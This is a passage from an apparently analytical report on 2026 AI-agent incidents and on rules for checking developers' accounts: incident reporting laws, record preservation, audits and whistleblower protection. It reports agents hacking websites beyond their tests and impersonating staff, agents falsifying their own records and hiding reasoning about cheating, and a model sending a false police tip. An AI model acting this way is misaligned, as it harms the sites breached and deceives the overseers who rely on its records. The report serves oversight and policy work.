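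The Medicare case makes Transluce's attribution more believable, because it shows OpenAI's agents doing much the same thing to an Australian health agency in the same week, but it does not confirm the details of the attempt on the institute. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal on September 10, which was 12 weeks after the break-in and 13 days before Transluce's report. That report therefore cannot have prompted the disclosure, though the wiki story might have.

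The latest activity is also easy to overstate. Transluce saw similar requests as recently as September 16. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, suggested in a headline that OpenAI's agents might still have been active in recent weeks. Transluce's claim is weaker, because others could have sent similar requests, especially once outsiders had published descriptions of what the agents did.

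### Two intrusions where the parties were known

Observers had less to investigate in October, when two organisations reported intrusions in which both sides were identified. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events involving Trajectory Labs in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Epoch says the agents accessed no private data.

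Epoch can check its own servers for signs of access, so it is well placed to make that claim. But it also wants people to trust its website, which gives it a reason to hope that no data leaked. A company involved in the events would have the same reason, so agreement between the two would add little. According to Epoch, the events took place during a third-party alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Epoch could hardly have learned that from its server logs, so it probably came from somebody involved in the test. Trajectory's records would be better evidence than Epoch's of what the agents had been told to do.

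In the other case, the target was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cathedral, a startup that sells cyber operations to the US military and government, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff had tried and failed for a few days before the agents got in through other companies' software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral submitted the results to an Anthropic programme that pays people for finding security flaws.

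Both companies say that the agents reached internal business systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to play this down, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than Cathedral's boast. Anthropic also said that the agents had not reached its source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The reported list of what Cathedral obtained includes salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but no code or weights. Cathedral would have gained a lot of publicity from taking either, so the absence of both from its list is better evidence than Anthropic's assurance.

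Cathedral presented the intrusion as a warning to every company in America, while Anthropic spoke of a "limited set" of systems. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done. The accusation makes Cathedral look bad, but it also implies that the intrusion went further than Cathedral had reported, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent that.

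Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral could confirm when it lost access, but only Anthropic's records can show when the alert came. "Some of the activity" might mean anything from a single odd login to most of the intrusion.

### Incidents that leave no public trace

The DseWiki case came to light because the agents wrote on a public site that kept deleted pages and published its logs, and because many of them used OpenAI's name. If any of these had been different, the researchers might have found nothing, or found posts they could not trace to anyone.

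In a contrasting case on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. No public page changed, so a volunteer searching the internet could not have found the incident. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic itself disclosed it in October.

Volunteers who search for more cases also tend to find ones that resemble the first. Within hours of the wiki story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the researchers had published. The group he belongs to soon listed likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, mostly a handful of posts that nobody had traced to a company. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026)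 describes some of the finds, including nearly 30 edits to a high school chemistry wiki. Agents with plainer names or different habits would be much harder to spot, so these searches can't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehaved more than other companies' agents or were just easier to recognise.

Using the same search, Wiedermann-Möller later found something more serious, signs that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Two outsiders, Von Arx and a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The SentinelOne researcher's opinion is more independent, because Von Arx had helped establish the pattern they were matching the activity to. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers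 thought the probing went beyond what its August report described.

The developer's own records can reveal far more. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* quotes a later notice in which OpenAI said its review had led it to notify dozens of third parties, including websites whose security its models might have bypassed and services they might have disrupted. But a developer's review also has gaps, because the company chooses what to look for and which cases meet its criteria.

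In principle, an observer could estimate from the two kinds of search how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose volunteers find 20 incidents, the developer finds 60, and 15 are on both lists. The volunteers have found a quarter of the developer's incidents. If the two searches are independent, the volunteers have probably found about a quarter of all incidents, so the total is about 80, including about 15 that neither search has found.

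The true total would probably be higher than the estimate, because incidents that leave obvious traces are easier for both sides to find, which inflates the overlap. Outsiders can't yet make even this rough estimate for OpenAI. Its published summaries don't name the third parties, so outsiders can't tell which incidents the volunteers had already found.

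## Rules on access to a developer's evidence

A regulator could estimate, without publishing any names, how many incidents both searches have missed. If OpenAI gave the regulator its list of third parties in confidence and the volunteers sent theirs, an official would only have to count the names on both lists. But OpenAI has no general duty to hand over such a list, because most reporting rules cover only severe incidents.

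To check a developer's account, outsiders need to learn that something happened, find the records intact, read them, question staff who can speak safely, and be free to publish the results. As of December 2026, the law helps most with the first of these, and voluntary promises cover some of the rest.

### Notice that something happened

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 sets deadlines in days for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets the number of days. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web.

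| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
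| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The code's deadlines run from the moment the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that doesn't look has nothing to report.

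SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

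*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below this threshold. The definition suggests a reason, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, and that leaves only the clause on deception. Agents did falsify parts of their own records during a test of hacking rather than of deception, but the state would still have to find that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

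That clause also depends on evidence that the developer holds. The outside reviewers found no falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI first gave them. A developer that had looked only at those transcripts could honestly have concluded that it had no deception to report. New York's law uses California's definition, so the attack would presumably fall outside that law too.

A legal duty to report incidents can make a developer's silence more informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an incident happened. If the developer would voluntarily disclose such an incident 30% of the time, silence lowers the observer's estimate only to 41%. If a legal duty raised the chance of disclosure to 90%, silence would lower the estimate to 9%. The duty doesn't make silence more informative about incidents below the legal reporting threshold.

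Three of GovAI's seven recommendations concern notice. Two would extend mandatory reporting, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Together they would probably have covered DseWiki, where agents in training or under test did little measurable harm. The third is for more reliable ways to attribute agents to whoever runs them, which might have let the wiki's moderator find out in June whom to contact.

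OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki incident. Twelve days after the story broke, it published voluntary disclosure targets in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which generally involve third parties, will take longer, so the firm deadlines apply to the cases least likely to have affected outsiders. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication.

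OpenAI released six reports with the framework, the earliest of which covers behaviour from October 2025. The company warned that the reports were not a complete account and did not show how often its models misbehave. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties made them public.

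The people whose systems an agent enters need notice too. OpenAI identified the June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal in August but told the government only on September 10, by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company's review had gone through 50 petabytes of data. That may explain why OpenAI took until August to find the break-in, but not why it waited until September to report it. Lehane acknowledged that the company should have been much faster and promised to alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident of an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline.

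Reports from outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a similar benefit in American aviation. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. This added information helps an observer because it can corroborate a report.

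### Preserved records

Mack (2026) reported on August 3, in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, that 15 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a letter telling it to keep its records of the Hugging Face attack. The request covered all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter is not a court order, but American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The letter came three weeks after the attack and could protect only records that still existed. No attorney general could have sent a similar letter about DseWiki in June, because none knew about the wiki.

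A standing rule would avoid this problem, and GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that none fully specified what people must preserve when they stop a system.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three categories of records that developers should retain and give investigators on request:

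- activity logs, such as the prompts an agent received, its written reasoning and its browser history
- system documentation and access, covering the training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools
- information about the tools themselves, including permissions and faults

In the Hugging Face case, the logs show what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. The system documentation might help explain why they believed there was an automated scorer when OpenAI had not set one up. The tool records could show which permissions the agents started with.

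An observer also needs to know how the developer trained a model before relying on its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. If the developer trained the model this way, a transcript that doesn't mention cheating is therefore weaker evidence of honesty.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise investigators to collect the most short-lived material first, such as the text in a model's working context. They also recommend hashing weights and datasets. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file.

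Developers could also hash transcripts and deposit the hashes with an outsider every day. If OpenAI had done this, the reviewers could have checked whether anyone had later trimmed the transcripts and the message board to match. But a hash can't show that a transcript was accurate to begin with.

### Access to the records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. The examples in the last column come from the OpenAI incidents and fit only roughly, since investigators often have a mixture of these types of access.

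| Access | What the investigator has | What they can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and operating records | A detailed account of causes that others can reproduce | OpenAI |
| Grey-box | Logs, instructions and records of agents' actions | A partial reconstruction with probable causes | The invited reviewers of the Hugging Face attack |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | What the system did, with low confidence about why | The researchers who found the DseWiki posts |

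Investigators with only black-box access depend on the developer's cooperation for anything more, and there is no standard procedure for getting it.

Public authorities have more power to obtain evidence. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. In the United States, state attorneys general can demand documents in an investigation, and California's is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. But these powers don't guarantee an investigation. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident, and recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

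Audits could give outsiders access before anything goes wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a baseline for all frontier developers.
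- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, reduces their reliance on the company's statements and covers the company more broadly. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

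The invited review of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of AAL-4, because the reviewers could not rule out that OpenAI had withheld matching parts of two sets of records. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations such as METR and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to question how much auditing the contributors recommend, though they gain little by saying that the two highest levels are out of reach.

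Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each has since committed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

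Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore hires its own auditor, presumably pays them, and can negotiate what they examine within the accord's broad terms. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. This might reveal a weak alarm system, but would not necessarily establish who ignored an alarm in June.

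An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and standardise their terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, a body that can revoke auditors' accreditation, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign the auditors.

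Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on September 12 that companies accept embedded evaluators. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to Perez. An evaluator already inside a company when an incident begins doesn't have to wait for an invitation, and may see the records before anyone selects which ones to share. But evaluators who depend on a company for continued access may soften their criticism, as the Hugging Face reviewers worried they had. The endorsements alone don't determine who chooses and pays the evaluators, or whom they may tell about a problem.

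### Interviews and protection for staff

Transcripts show what agents did, but often only employees can explain why a company let them continue. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors' access should include staff interviews and governance records. The reporting laws give journalists and independent researchers no right to either. An auditor with that access could choose whom to interview, rather than accept the company's list, and could question each person alone. In OpenAI's case, the obvious people to ask are the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the tests did not need to stop.

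SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against some employees who report a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have covered what Reuters' sources told Reuters. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee who reports worrying behaviour that breaks no rule may have less protection.

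OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists retaliation as misconduct and invites staff to report AI safety concerns. Under the disclosure framework, employees who are overruled can also take a case to senior leadership. These promises are useful while managers want to hear about problems, but senior leaders may have the most to lose from disclosure. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure it protects employees from retaliation, which also let the company know that officials were watching.

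Like mine inspections that don't depend on a tip, regular audits could also protect informants. If auditors routinely interview staff and read records, a manager has more trouble telling whether a tip led them to ask about a particular night.

### Freedom to publish

Under the EU code, companies send their reports to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Under the White House accord, external auditors report to a committee of the company's board. An outsider may therefore learn that a report exists but be unable to compare it with other evidence. This happened when the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report on the wiki had arrived.

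Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted reports while giving the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions. GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix failures, have someone check that they do so, and ensure that other companies learn from the failures.

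Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. How they use it is unclear, and sharing with competitors does not help an outside observer unless somebody publishes the results.

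### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers can reasonably object that investigators might see trade secrets, such as training methods, and may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the Hugging Face reviewers found that such summaries could play down deception.

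User privacy is a stronger objection to keeping logs for long. Conversations can contain medical or financial details, and removing names may not be enough, because other details can identify a person. This objection is weaker for training and test runs that involve no customers, such as ExploitGym. Developers could keep those transcripts in full and set shorter limits for ordinary conversations, extending them when someone flags a possible incident. Investigators could search customer records on the company's premises instead of taking copies.

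Publishing a transcript can also help an attacker if it reveals a working password or an unrepaired flaw. That justifies withholding the dangerous detail until someone has changed the password or fixed the flaw, but not keeping the news from the affected organisation, which may need to act immediately. A developer could privately notify the victim and a regulator immediately, then publish the rest later. If it wants more time, it could give the regulator a reason and a publication date, so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

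Victims may want secrecy too. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named. This is considerate, but it makes the incidents harder for outsiders to verify. A confidential register would let an official confirm the incidents without exposing the victims.

### Penalties and candour

A developer that expects a fine or a lawsuit may prefer not to report an incident or investigate it closely. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because fines deter voluntary reports. They suggest AI may need separate systems for the two purposes. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees.

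Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $R$ in fines, lawsuits and lost business, that being caught hiding it costs $C$, and that outsiders discover hidden incidents with probability $q$. A developer that cares only about money reports when

$$R < qC$$

If outsiders discover a third of hidden incidents, roughly the proportion estimated for corporate frauds, the penalty for hiding one must be at least three times the cost of reporting it to make reporting worthwhile. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so if this penalty were the only incentive, a developer would report only if doing so cost less than about $333,000. Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of discovery, $q$, and a safe harbour, which shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions, lowers the cost of reporting, $R$.

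GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from another policy research group, IAPS, similarly argues for shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

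A company could abuse a safe harbour by reporting an incident to escape paying for the harm it caused. A sensible safe harbour would protect the act of reporting, leave victims free to sue using other evidence, and lapse if the company reported late or left out something important. An admission made under it would also be weaker evidence, as the mine supervisor's was under immunity. A regulator that offers a safe harbour therefore has more reason to insist on seeing the transcripts.

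Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for outside researchers and auditors too, if they act in good faith and follow established practice. The people who found the DseWiki posts could read them on a public site, but a researcher who had to test a developer's model to trace an incident might break its terms of use. Without protection, the researcher would have to decide whether the finding was worth the risk of a lawsuit.
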